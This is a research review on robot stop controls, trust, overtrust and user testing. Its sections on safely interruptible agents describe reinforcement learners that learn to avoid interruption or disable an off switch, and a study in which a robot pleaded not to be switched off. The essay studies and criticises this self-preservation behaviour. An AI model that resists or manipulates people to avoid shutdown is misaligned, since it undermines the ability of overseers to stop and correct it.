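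The fall in anxiety is probably not due to chance. The paper gives no standard deviations, but if they were about 1.2 points, 36 independent answers per experiment would give a p-value of about 0.002. The smaller fall in unexpected behaviour, from 3.0 to 2.5, would give about 0.08. The actual evidence is weaker because people in the same group watched the same robot, so their answers weren't independent. Most participants also didn't return a questionnaire, and the respondents differed between experiments, with 10 students among the 36 in the first and 16 among the 36 in the second.

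The main problem is that the robot also performed better in the second experiment, and people who get the right drink have less reason to be anxious, with or without a button. A fairer comparison would include only customers whose robot succeeded without help (21 tasks in the first experiment and 35 in the second). If customers who had the button but didn't use it were still calmer, its presence would be a plausible reason. Terashima and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their idea is reasonable, since people without the button averaged 4.5 out of 5 when asked whether they had wanted to give further instructions or point out failures. But a proper test would randomly assign people to use the same robot with or without the button.

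### When a robot learns from being interrupted

If a robot keeps learning while it works, stopping it can also change how it does later tasks. The robot may learn to avoid being stopped rather than to do the task better.

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how interruptions affect reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It should go outside, because that work is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, less than the 0.6 it earns indoors. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes from outside.

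Whether it does so depends on the learning method. Two well-known methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of going outside differently. For a single trip, leaving out details such as the discount on later rewards, the estimates are:

*Q-learning: value of the best action available outside = 1*

*Sarsa: average value of the action that actually follows = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5*

Q-learning compares 1 with 0.6 and sends the robot outside, while Sarsa compares 0.5 with 0.6 and keeps it indoors. Q-learning works this way only if the software treats the shutdown as an action that someone forced on the robot. If the software treats the shutdown as part of the environment, like the rain, Q-learning becomes biased too.

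Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that it eventually chooses actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. The proof assumes, among other things, that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation, so interruptions must be rare enough to allow this. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. The update uses an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. In the warehouse, that action is carrying the box, which brings the estimate back to 1.

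The difference depends on whether the quantity that each method is designed to maximise includes the effects of forced actions. A common explanation was instead that Sarsa learns "on-policy", from the behaviour it is currently following, whereas Q-learning can learn about the best behaviour while following another. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this can't be the reason, because the modified Sarsa is also on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

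One test used a small simulated grid where a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries many versions of a behaviour and favours those that earn the most. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, although the modified Sarsa wavered in some runs. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a good behaviour could easily be made safely interruptible. The evolution strategy's result shows that at least one such method isn't safely interruptible without modification.

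Training an agent to ignore interference can also make it ignore harm to its own abilities. In a second grid, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two agents that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, because their training methods also ignored the random moves. A service robot trained in the same way might take no account of damage to its own gripper.

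Deleting interrupted tasks from the training data can leave it biased, as *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with an example. The same problem can arise in the kitchen. Suppose the arm can reach round the laptop, which always works and earns 0.8, or straight past it, which is faster. Half the time, the direct reach succeeds and earns 1. Otherwise it would hit the laptop and earn 0, so its true average is 0.5. The user stops the arm whenever it is about to hit the laptop. If the developer deletes those attempts, only the successful ones remain, and the direct reach seems to be worth 1. The robot then chooses it every time, and the user has to stop it more often.

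### Human interventions as training data

Developers often want robots to learn from interventions, because many interventions mark a mistake and some also show how to fix it. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by expert operators, who take over the robot by remote control. A second network estimates how close the robot is to completing its task. The method uses these estimates to label each action in the training data by whether it improved the robot's prospects, and the VLA learns to produce the better actions. On some of the hardest tasks, the method roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled throughput. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

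*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts the method for humanoids in shops and labels every human correction as good, whatever the second network estimates. That is risky if the corrections are poor. *ROVE* (2026) points out that humanoids' many joints and complex hands make them hard to control remotely, so operators' corrections are often flawed. A robot that copies them can learn hesitant or wrong movements.

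A robot can also learn from a person's decision to intervene, without copying the correction. In *RLIF*, by Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), the action just before an intervention receives a reward of −1, and actions that don't lead to one receive 0, so the robot learns to avoid interventions. People only have to recognise a mistake, which is often easier than correcting it well. In simulations, RLIF performed two to three times better on average than the best versions of a standard imitation method.

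The method assumes that people are more likely to intervene when the robot does something bad. But a home user may stop a good reach because the phone is ringing, and the robot would be penalised for it. Switching to Q-learning wouldn't solve this, because the method makes the interruption part of the reward, so the learner can't ignore it.

Missed faults cause the opposite error. If the restaurant robot had learned this way, the seven failures that nobody reported would have brought no penalty, just like correct deliveries. A robot can reduce its penalties either by making fewer mistakes or by making ones that people don't notice.

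The timing of people's interruptions makes it even harder to tell which action caused a problem. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while or had lost progress. The robot's action at that moment was usually no worse than its other actions, so penalizing the last action may miss the one that caused the problem. The supervisors' corrections were also worse than human demonstrations of the same tasks.

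Teegavarapu and colleagues instead give the robot a small bonus for the corrective actions, to encourage it to explore in that direction. A simple bonus can teach the robot to repeat mistakes, because reinforcement learning passes value back to earlier actions. If a bad reach prompted a helpful correction, the reach could gain value too. To prevent this, they keep two value estimates. The robot acts on the estimate that includes the bonus, but only the estimate based solely on the task reward is used to pass value back to earlier actions.

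They used the method to improve a VLA on two tasks for a two-armed robot and compared it with a method that combines imitating the corrections with reinforcement learning. The robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 trials, compared with none for the other method. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10. The second result comes from very few trials, but both tasks also needed fewer interventions during training.

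These methods mostly rely on people who can take over and steer the robot. Someone at home who just says "stop" gives the robot no example to follow and often no reason. The app could ask for the reason after the errand, with choices such as "wrong object", "in my way" and "changed my mind". Only the first should count as a mistake by the robot. A stop without a reason should bring neither a penalty nor a bonus. The same should apply to every emergency stop, because a robot that learns to avoid its emergency stop is more dangerous than one that keeps fetching the wrong object.

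## What status information and stop controls do to trust and willingness to intervene

Status displays and stop controls can raise or lower people's trust in a robot, and more trust isn't always better. Someone whose robot has fetched the right drink fifty times may stop looking up from their paperwork to check on it. If the robot then lights up the wrong drink to show what it is about to fetch, they may not see the light or press the stop button.

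### Trust, reliance and intervention

Studies need to distinguish between trust, reliance and intervention. Intervention means whether people stop the robot when it makes a mistake. Studies usually use "trust" to mean stated trust, which is what people report in a questionnaire.

How much someone trusts a robot may not predict whether they will stop it. A care home visitor who distrusts the robot may let it carry on because they feel it isn't theirs to stop, while a resident who trusts it may stop it often because it always picks up where it left off. Even people who notice a problem may hesitate to intervene, as participants did in the Mirror Eyes experiment.

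Suppose a robot fetches 100 drinks and reaches for the wrong can on 10 of those errands. This table uses invented numbers to compare three designs.

| Invented results | No highlighting | Chosen can lit up | Alarm before every reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Wrong reaches that the user stops | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Correct reaches that the user stops | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 | 45 of 90 |

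The user trusts the robot most when it doesn't highlight the can it has chosen, but only because the user misses most of its mistakes. When the robot lights up the can, the user sees how often it picks the wrong one and trusts it less. The user also prevents five more mistakes, but makes three more false stops. The alarm lowers trust too, but it makes the user stop half of all reaches, whether they are right or wrong. Lower trust is therefore good only if it helps people stop the robot at the right moments.

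*Trust in the Danger Zone* reports an experiment in which information lowered people's trust in a robot only when it contradicted the robot's judgement. The robot judged whether a scene was dangerous, and people could see the scene for themselves. Their trust averaged about 4 out of 5 when the visible signs of danger matched the robot's judgement, but about 2.5 when they didn't. Hiding the scene could have kept ratings high, but people would have had no way to check the robot.

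### What the largest meta-analysis shows

On average, people's trust in a robot depends most on how well it works. Hancock and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, combined the available studies in a meta-analysis that updated their earlier one from 2011. They grouped the influences on trust into those related to the robot, the person and the context. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, used their results to check a computer model and lists these correlations:

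| Influence | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 |
| Robot attributes | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Human ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Team factors | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 |
| Human characteristics | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Task factors | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in trust associated with that influence, which is 36% for performance and 20% for attributes.

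The table doesn't show how much transparency contributes to trust. Kalluri counts transparency as a robot attribute and elsewhere gives it a correlation of 0.45, but gives warmth and communication the same correlation and interval. All three figures are probably the result for the whole category, so a status display might affect trust much more or much less than 0.45 suggests. Sources also differ on what the category includes. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics* (2026) lists only appearance and personality as attributes, and places predictability under performance.

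The number of studies is also uncertain, because Kalluri gives it as 69 in one place and 142 in another. The larger number is the total across the six categories, so it probably includes some studies more than once.

A second meta-analysis, *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), supports the finding about performance. It sorted 21 studies by what people risked when they trusted the robot. Trust was most likely to rise in studies where people had to rely on a robot without knowing how competent it was.

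Explaining a failure may not undo the damage to trust. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (2023), about 50 people saw an industrial robot fail, and their average trust fell from 84.75 to 64.31. Whether the failure was easy or hard to understand made no significant difference to general trust. But an explanation that doesn't restore trust can still be useful, for example by helping the user decide whether to let the robot try again.

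Extra information might also overload people. In 2022, Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on this in safety-critical fields and found that transparency tended to improve people's situation awareness and performance without adding to their mental workload. However, supervising the automation was part of these people's work, and someone filling in a tax return while a robot fetches a drink has less attention to spare.

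### Mixed results for transparency, control and warmth

Findings on how transparency affects trust in robots are mixed. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (2025) reports that people trusted a robot more when its behaviour was explainable and when it was legible. Neither change significantly affected their anxiety.

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on trust when a healthcare robot explained itself. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) found higher trust when a coaching robot asked permission before sharing personal data. *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) compared a warm, proactive robot with a reserved one that mostly waited for questions.

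| | Wang and colleagues | Nilgar and colleagues | Heron and Lau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 176, each watching one video | 200, each watching four videos | 29 in person, 24 in the main analysis |
| What varied | Explanations and sociability | Explanations, control over data and proactivity | Warmth and help, as a package |
| Stated trust | No significant difference on any of five subscales | 3.96 and 4.10 without control, 4.46 and 4.81 with it (1 to 7) | 39 with the reserved robot, 67 with the warm one (0 to 100) |
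| Behaviour | 68% chose the robot's advice over the user's memory | Not measured | Task accuracy of 60% with the reserved robot and 66% with the warm one, not a significant difference |

None of the three measured whether people would stop a robot that was making a mistake.

### An explanation that changed people's reasoning

In Wang and colleagues' video, a robot tells its user at 4 PM that it is time to take their medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM. One version of the robot repeats its information, while the other explains it with records that mention an iPad and the family's shared account. Viewers imagined being the user and decided when to take the medication.

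The explanation didn't change how much people trusted the robot, but it changed what they thought had happened. Without the explanation, 50% of viewers attributed the disagreement to the user, for example to a faulty memory, compared with 22% with it. The share who thought someone else had changed the robot's information was 5% without the explanation and 35% with it.

People's decisions varied with their theories about the cause. Of those who blamed the user, 87% chose the robot's time, compared with 34% of those who suspected that someone had changed its information. The explanation therefore moved people towards a theory that made them more cautious, which a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown.

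The explanation may also have reduced reliance. Among people who chose one of the two times, 63% of those given the explanation followed the robot, compared with 73% of those not given it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 3-point rise to a 25-point fall, so the study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as a tendency towards overtrust, meaning more trust than the robot deserves. This is hard to judge because viewers never learned which time was correct, so the robot may have been right. Better evidence of overtrust is that 16 of the 35 people who blamed the robot, for example for a malfunction, still chose its time. For a decision about medication, checking the label or calling a pharmacist would be safer than trusting either the robot or one's memory, so a good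 display would suggest doing one of those.

### Whether having control makes people more trusting

In Nilgar and colleagues' study, viewers watched videos of an on-screen robot that collected data from someone's activity tracker, including signs of exercise and sex, and discussed it with that person's human coach. In two of the four videos, the person could first approve or block what the robot would share. Trust was higher in those two videos. Ratings of how appropriately the robot treated the person's privacy differed even more, at 4.17 and 4.75 compared with 2.77 and 2.94 in the other two.

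Explanations without control seemed to achieve little, but the design can't separate their effect from that of proactivity. The study used only four of the eight possible combinations of explanation, control and proactivity. The robot that explained more was also the proactive one in the videos with control, but the non-proactive one in the videos without control. Part of the apparent effect of control could therefore come from an interaction between explanation and proactivity.

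Approving what a robot will share is also different from stopping its arm. Terashima and colleagues' restaurant study is closer to a kitchen setting. Customers who had a button to report failures were less anxious than those without one, but their robot also worked better, so the button may not explain the difference.

If a stop control does reassure people, they may check on the robot less often and miss the moment when they need to stop it. A visible button may instead make people check more often, by reminding them that the robot can be wrong. To find out, researchers would have to record how often people check on the same robot with and without the button.

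### Warmth and helpfulness

Heron and Lau had people solve a mystery with Misty, a small robot that talked to them without a hidden human operator. In one task, they had to identify a suspect by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the other, they searched technical logs, and the robot could give only general advice. The warm version offered encouragement, acknowledged frustration and stepped in when people seemed stuck. The reserved version gave direct answers and brief check-ins.

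People trusted the warm robot much more than the reserved one, even though they solved the tasks no more accurately with it. The warm robot was also more useful. It gave helpful guidance in 84% of its exchanges, compared with 68% for the reserved robot, and made unhelpful contributions in 2%, compared with 8%. So the study can't show how much of the extra trust came from the kind words.

The result also depends on which sessions are included. Heron and Lau left out five sessions in which speech recognition failed so often that the conversation broke down. With these sessions included, the warm robot's estimated advantage on the same trust scale was only 7 points (95% credible interval −2 to 17). The larger sample is more relevant to home robots, because users with accents or noisy kitchens can't be left out.

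Wang and colleagues' study also varied how warm the robot was. The more sociable robot greeted the user, remembered earlier conversations and showed empathy, but people didn't trust it significantly more. They followed its advice in 74% of cases, compared with 62% for the less sociable robot, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither study shows that warmth makes people worse at catching mistakes, but a designer shouldn't take higher trust in a friendly robot as evidence that the robot is better.

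### Following a robot that has just made a mistake

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the best-known evidence of overtrust, a mock fire staged by Paul Robinette and colleagues. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles.

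While the volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked exit they had come in through.

In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost. With only 13 people in that group, the 95% confidence interval still allows for up to 25% of people refusing. In smaller follow-up tests, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. People began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

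Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they were concerned that people seemed to believe in the robot's stated purpose even after seeing it fail. A robot labelled "Care Assistant" might gain similar authority in a care home.

The volunteers had some reason to follow the robot, though. The familiar hallway was full of smoke, and a robot that is bad at finding a meeting room may still have the correct locations of the exits. Its earlier mistake also gave them no reason to think the rear exit was blocked.

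### Whether people believed they were in danger

People in an experiment may assume that the researchers have made everything safe. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans demonstrated this in 1965, when they asked people to do things that looked very dangerous, such as picking up a venomous snake or taking a coin out of acid. Many tried, and said afterwards that they had expected the experimenters to protect them. Someone who follows a robot through smoke in a university's experiment may likewise be trusting the university rather than the robot.

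This objection doesn't fully explain the evacuation result, because people did question the robot when it made an obvious mistake in front of them. But it leaves unclear how much they would risk in a real fire. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), Wagner, who worked on the mock fire, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory results show how people react in real emergencies. He also cites another team's evacuation experiment, in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. That experiment used a crowd, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they show how much the result can depend on the set-up.

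Simulations gave different results again. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and decided whether to let a robot guide them. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. It's unclear whether the physical robot, the smoke or the university setting caused the difference.

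Explanations can make people follow a robot more readily, as *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in a simulated emergency where the robot sent people one way while a crowd went another. This is useful when the robot is right, but a persuasive explanation from a robot that is wrong may overcome doubts that would have protected people. This is another reason for the kitchen robot to describe the can it has chosen instead of assuring the user that it is the lemon soda.

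The evacuation studies measured whether people followed directions, not whether they stopped a robot. Intervening in the kitchen may be harder in one respect, because the user has to interrupt their work and act to prevent the mistake. But the user knows which drink they asked for, whereas the volunteers in the mock fire couldn't see which exit was safe.

### Obeying a faulty robot at home

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested a companion robot in a home setting with 40 participants. The robot worked correctly for some participants and made mistakes for others. It then made odd requests, such as throwing away unopened letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot.

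In one study, people rated a faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but its mistakes had little effect on whether they did as it asked. Their compliance depended more on the request itself, including whether they could undo the result. A display that lowers people's stated trust in a robot may therefore leave their behaviour unchanged.

The same objection applies here as in the mock fire. The letters and the plant belonged to someone else's research project, so people could reasonably assume that doing as the robot asked would cause no harm. They might have been less obliging with their own post. Still, the effect of irreversible consequences suggests that a robot should point them out. For example, "The can is open" makes the stakes clearer than "Picking up the can".

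### Reluctance to switch a robot off

In 2018, Aike Horstmann and colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany tested whether a robot could talk people out of switching it off. Eighty-five people each spent some time with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and could then choose whether to switch it off. With 43 of them, the robot begged not to be switched off and said it was scared.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the robot object left it on, whereas all 42 people who heard no objection switched it off. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, Fisher's exact test). The other 30 who heard the objection switched the robot off, but took about twice as long on average as people who heard none. Some of those who left it on felt sorry for the robot, and others didn't want to act against its wishes.

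Horstmann and colleagues also varied how the robot behaved beforehand. With some people it chatted in a friendly, humanlike way, and with others it stuck to the task like a machine. People hesitated longest when the machinelike robot objected, perhaps because they hadn't expected it to show emotion. A businesslike manner therefore doesn't prevent hesitation if the robot suddenly pleads with its user.

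The participants had no pressing reason to switch the robot off, since it had done nothing wrong and leaving it on would cause no harm. The study therefore doesn't show that 30% of people would fail to stop a pleading robot that was about to spill soda into their laptop. But even a short hesitation could matter. In the kitchen example, a user who says "stop" halts the arm 0.4 seconds before the spill, so hesitating for half a second would be enough to ruin the laptop.

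### What a robot should say when someone stops it

A robot should never appeal to its user's sympathy to avoid being stopped. It may need to warn them about a consequence of stopping it, such as a humanoid falling when it loses power, but the consequence must be real and the warning must not delay the stop. Ideally, the user learns about the consequence before they need the stop control. These invented examples show the difference.

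| Situation | Avoid | Better |
|---|---|---|
| The user says "stop" | "Oh no, I was nearly there!" | "Stopped. I'm still holding the open can." |
| The robot took the wrong can | "I'm so sorry! I promise to do better." | "I took the melon soda by mistake. I'll check with you when there are two similar cans." |
| Someone reaches for a humanoid's power switch | "Please don't switch me off!" | "I'll fall if the power goes off. The pause button makes me sit down." |

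An apology can raise trust without making the robot any more reliable. *Between Fear and Trust* (2022) cites a study in which people trusted a robot more, and were more willing to use it again, when it showed more positive emotion and apologised for its mistakes. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 people, a robot's apologies and promises repaired trust when it offered them while asking people to trust it again, but not when it offered them immediately after the mistake.

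That timing could be dangerous. A robot that has just taken the wrong can might apologise as it reaches for the next one, when its user should be checking. If it apologises at all, it should also say what went wrong and what it will do differently, and then actually make that change. Repeated apologies also become less effective. Kalluri cites research in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations.

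A robot's friendliness needs similar care. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* (2025) distinguishes trust in a robot's performance from trust in it as a social companion. A lonely resident may enjoy a friendly robot's company, which is a good reason to make it friendly. But the resident may then feel rude interrupting it, or assume that a robot that remembers their grandchildren's names will also remember which soda they like. The robot can be friendly in conversation and still report faults and respond to stops plainly.

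People can come to overtrust even a robot without charm if it works well. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, describe how people who repeatedly see a robot perform well come to trust it in general. That trust can carry over to errands the robot handles less well, so the display should point out what is different about the current errand, for example with the message "Two similar cans: please check my choice."

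Practice might also make people more willing to intervene. On the first day, the installer could ask everyone in the household or care home to stop the robot during a harmless errand, then let it continue. They would learn where the control is and see that using it doesn't break the robot or offend anyone. None of these studies tested such practice, but it would take only a few minutes, and people would have used the control at least once before needing it in a hurry.

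## Testing the design with users

A designer has to test whether the person at the kitchen table would stop a robot that was reaching for the wrong can, because trust ratings can't show this. The test has to include that mistake and keep participants busy with something else, so that the designer can count how often they stop the robot in time.

### Faults among correct errands

The first step is to list the faults worth testing, preferably with someone who would use the robot. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) did this with Tyler Schrenk, a project researcher with quadriplegia, for a robot arm that feeds people who can't feed themselves. Their list included robot errors, such as missing a piece of food, as well as the user getting drawn into a conversation, clicking the wrong button, or losing voice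 control in a noisy room.

For the kitchen robot, the list of faults might include taking the wrong can, setting the right can down on the laptop, and displaying "Holding the can" when the gripper is empty. For each fault, the designer should define the moment when it becomes too late to stop the robot, such as when the gripper closes on the open can.

Testers then have the robot make some of these mistakes at random points among correct errands. In the Mirror Eyes experiment, Krüger and colleagues fixed the duration of each movement so that key events came at the same time in every trial. Otherwise, differences in the robot's speed would have looked like differences in how quickly people reacted.

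However, four of their six trials contained a fault, and anyone who sees that many mistakes will start watching for more. At home, a fault might occur once in 50 errands. Few tests could match that rate, because collecting 80 faults would take 4,000 errands. A workable compromise is to give each person several correct errands before the first fault, and to analyse first faults separately because people are not yet expecting them. *Signal or 'Noise'*, a 2026 study of reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory, supports this. When a robot made several errors in one interaction, people speculated about its next mistake or jeered at it.

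Participants also need real work, such as filling in an expenses form, with a small payment for each correct entry. Their score on the form matters too, because if a design helps people catch every fault but halves the number of entries they complete, they may be no better off than if they had fetched the soda themselves.

The cameras and the robot's log have to share a clock so that the researchers can work out when the fault became perceptible, when the participant looked up, when they gave the stop command and when the robot came to rest. The researchers should record reactions separately from stops, because a participant can react to a fault without stopping the robot. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, 97.67% of errors drew a reaction, but people volunteered information about only 58.14% of them. Neither figure is a measure of how often people stopped the robot.

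People in that study took 18.81 seconds to react on average, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. A spread that large suggests a few very slow reactions pulled up the average. Either the median or the share of people who react in time describes such data better.

After the last errand, the researchers ask which mistakes the participant noticed. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) excluded people who reported no errors, which made sense because it tested how well a robot could detect the errors people had seen. A test of stop controls has to include such people because they missed the fault. The interview can also identify people who saw the fault but let the robot carry on, and who wouldn't be helped by a louder signal.

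### Sorting the outcomes

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Timely stop | Someone stops the robot, and it comes to rest before the fault does harm |
| Late stop | Someone stops the robot, but it comes to rest too late |
| Missed fault | Nobody stops the robot |
| False stop | Someone stops a robot that was acting correctly |
| Time to stop | The time from when the fault becomes perceptible until the robot is at rest |
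| Recovery | Whether the errand then ends correctly, how long that takes and who had to help |

The main result should be the share of faults that users stop in time. Time to stop can be measured only when someone stops the robot, so the average can improve under a new design just because slower users no longer respond at all.

Suppose 20 people each send the robot on ten errands, four with a seeded fault and six without. That makes 80 faults and 120 correct runs, with these invented results:

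| Outcome | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timely stops | 60 of 80 faults | 75% |
| Late stops | 12 of 80 faults | 15% |
| Missed faults | 8 of 80 faults | 10% |
| False stops | 6 of 120 correct runs | 5% |

People stopped 72 of the 80 faults, but 12 of those stops came too late. The designer should first work on helping people stop the robot faster. If every late stop had come in time, the share of faults stopped in time would rise from 75% to 90%, whereas stopping every missed fault in time would raise it only to 85%.

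The recordings show which part of the design to change. If people looked up early but searched for their phones, they need a closer button or a voice command. If they looked up late, the robot should mark the can sooner or make a sound before reaching for it. If they gave the command in time and the arm kept moving, the delay is in the robot. For the eight missed faults, a sound may help people who never looked up, and the robot could ask for confirmation whenever a can is open. If most of the false stops followed one message, such as "Trying another route", the designer should reword it.

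A false-stop rate of 5% looks low, but correct errands are far more common at home than in the test. With one fault in 50 errands, 1,000 errands would contain 20 faults and 980 correct runs. At the test's rates, the user would stop 18 of the faults and 49 of the correct runs, so the share of stops that interrupted a correct robot would be

*49 ÷ (49 + 18) = 73%*

The real share would differ, because people who rarely see a fault may watch the robot less and also suspect it less.

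The 75% figure is less certain than 80 faults would suggest. If all the faults were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. But each person faced four of them, and an attentive person may catch all four. If the results from one person have a correlation of 0.3, the usual correction divides the number of faults by

*1 + (faults per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9*

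This leaves the equivalent of 42 independent faults and widens the margin of error to about 13 percentage points. Recruiting more people would narrow it faster than giving the same people more errands.

### How many commands and how many people

Suppose the robot obeys all 90 stop commands in a test. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If it fails at a rate *p*, the chance of 90 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁹⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

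*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%*

Even if the robot obeys all 90 commands in a test, it could still ignore about one command in 30. This is the one-sided 95% upper limit, which is roughly three divided by the number of attempts when there are no failures. A two-sided 95% interval would reach 4.0%. A single failure in the 90 attempts would raise the one-sided limit to about 5.2%.

Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 successes in a row. That is too many for a user test, so engineers have to establish an emergency stop's reliability through its design and automated testing. For a voice command, the variety of attempts also matters. Fifteen people who each say "stop" six times, from different distances and with the television on, reveal more than one engineer who says it 90 times in a quiet laboratory.

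Comparing two designs calls for a different calculation. If each participant tries both, the approximate number of people needed is

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ difference to detect)²*

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The Mirror Eyes display made people 0.86 seconds faster at stopping early faults. If the differences between each person's two times have a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, detecting a gain of that size takes

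*7.85 × (2.5 ÷ 0.86)² = 66.3*

or 67 people. An exact calculation adds one or two more. With 33 people, the number in that experiment, the chance of detecting the gain would be only about 50%.

The 2.5 seconds is an assumption. Krüger and colleagues give the standard deviations of the stop times, 2.77 seconds with plain eyes and 1.85 with Mirror Eyes, but not of the differences. That depends on the correlation *r* between each person's two times:

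*SD² = 2.77² + 1.85² − 2 × r × 2.77 × 1.85*

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the differences | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 s | 118 |
| 0.47 | 2.5 s | 67 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 s | 31 |

A small pilot study would give a rough idea of which row is closest.

Many studies are smaller than this. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a median of 20 participants for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports a calculated chance of only 41% that its experiments, with 25 participants, would clearly support one of its hypotheses.

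Small samples are enough to detect large effects. Using data from online videos, *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) estimated that 22 people would give 95% power to detect a difference between a plain robot and one that used speech and body language. But effects can shrink in real settings. In a study by Schreiter and colleagues, museum visitors understood a robot's signals much less well than online viewers did. A sample size based on videos is therefore best treated as a minimum.

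### Pausing the task to ask questions

A stop shows that someone objected to what the robot was doing, but not what they understood. Testers often measure understanding by freezing the task at random moments and asking users about the current situation. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* explains that people asked afterwards may forget details or reconstruct them, which this method avoids.

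In the kitchen, the researcher would halt the arm, blank the display and ask the participant to look away. The questions can follow the three levels of situation awareness:

- Perceiving: "Where was the arm?"
- Understanding: "Which can has the robot chosen, and is it the one you asked for?"
- Predicting: "What will it do next? If you said 'stop' now, what would it do with the can?"

The scores need a correction for guessing. With two cans, someone who guesses will pick the right one half the time. If 80% of answers are right, the share of people who knew is closer to (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

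Questions also change what people do next. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) warns that questions may direct people's attention to the relevant information. A participant just asked about the can will probably watch it on the next errand. Pausing for questions also removes the participant's chance to stop the fault. It is therefore better to ask these questions during extra errands, after the errands used to count stops.

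*Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* outlines six problems with freezing a task to measure awareness and examines eye tracking as an alternative. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt anyone, but it can't show whether a person who looked at the melon soda realised it was the wrong can. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier still, but the aviation review notes that people with poor awareness may not know it.

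### What the questionnaires can't show

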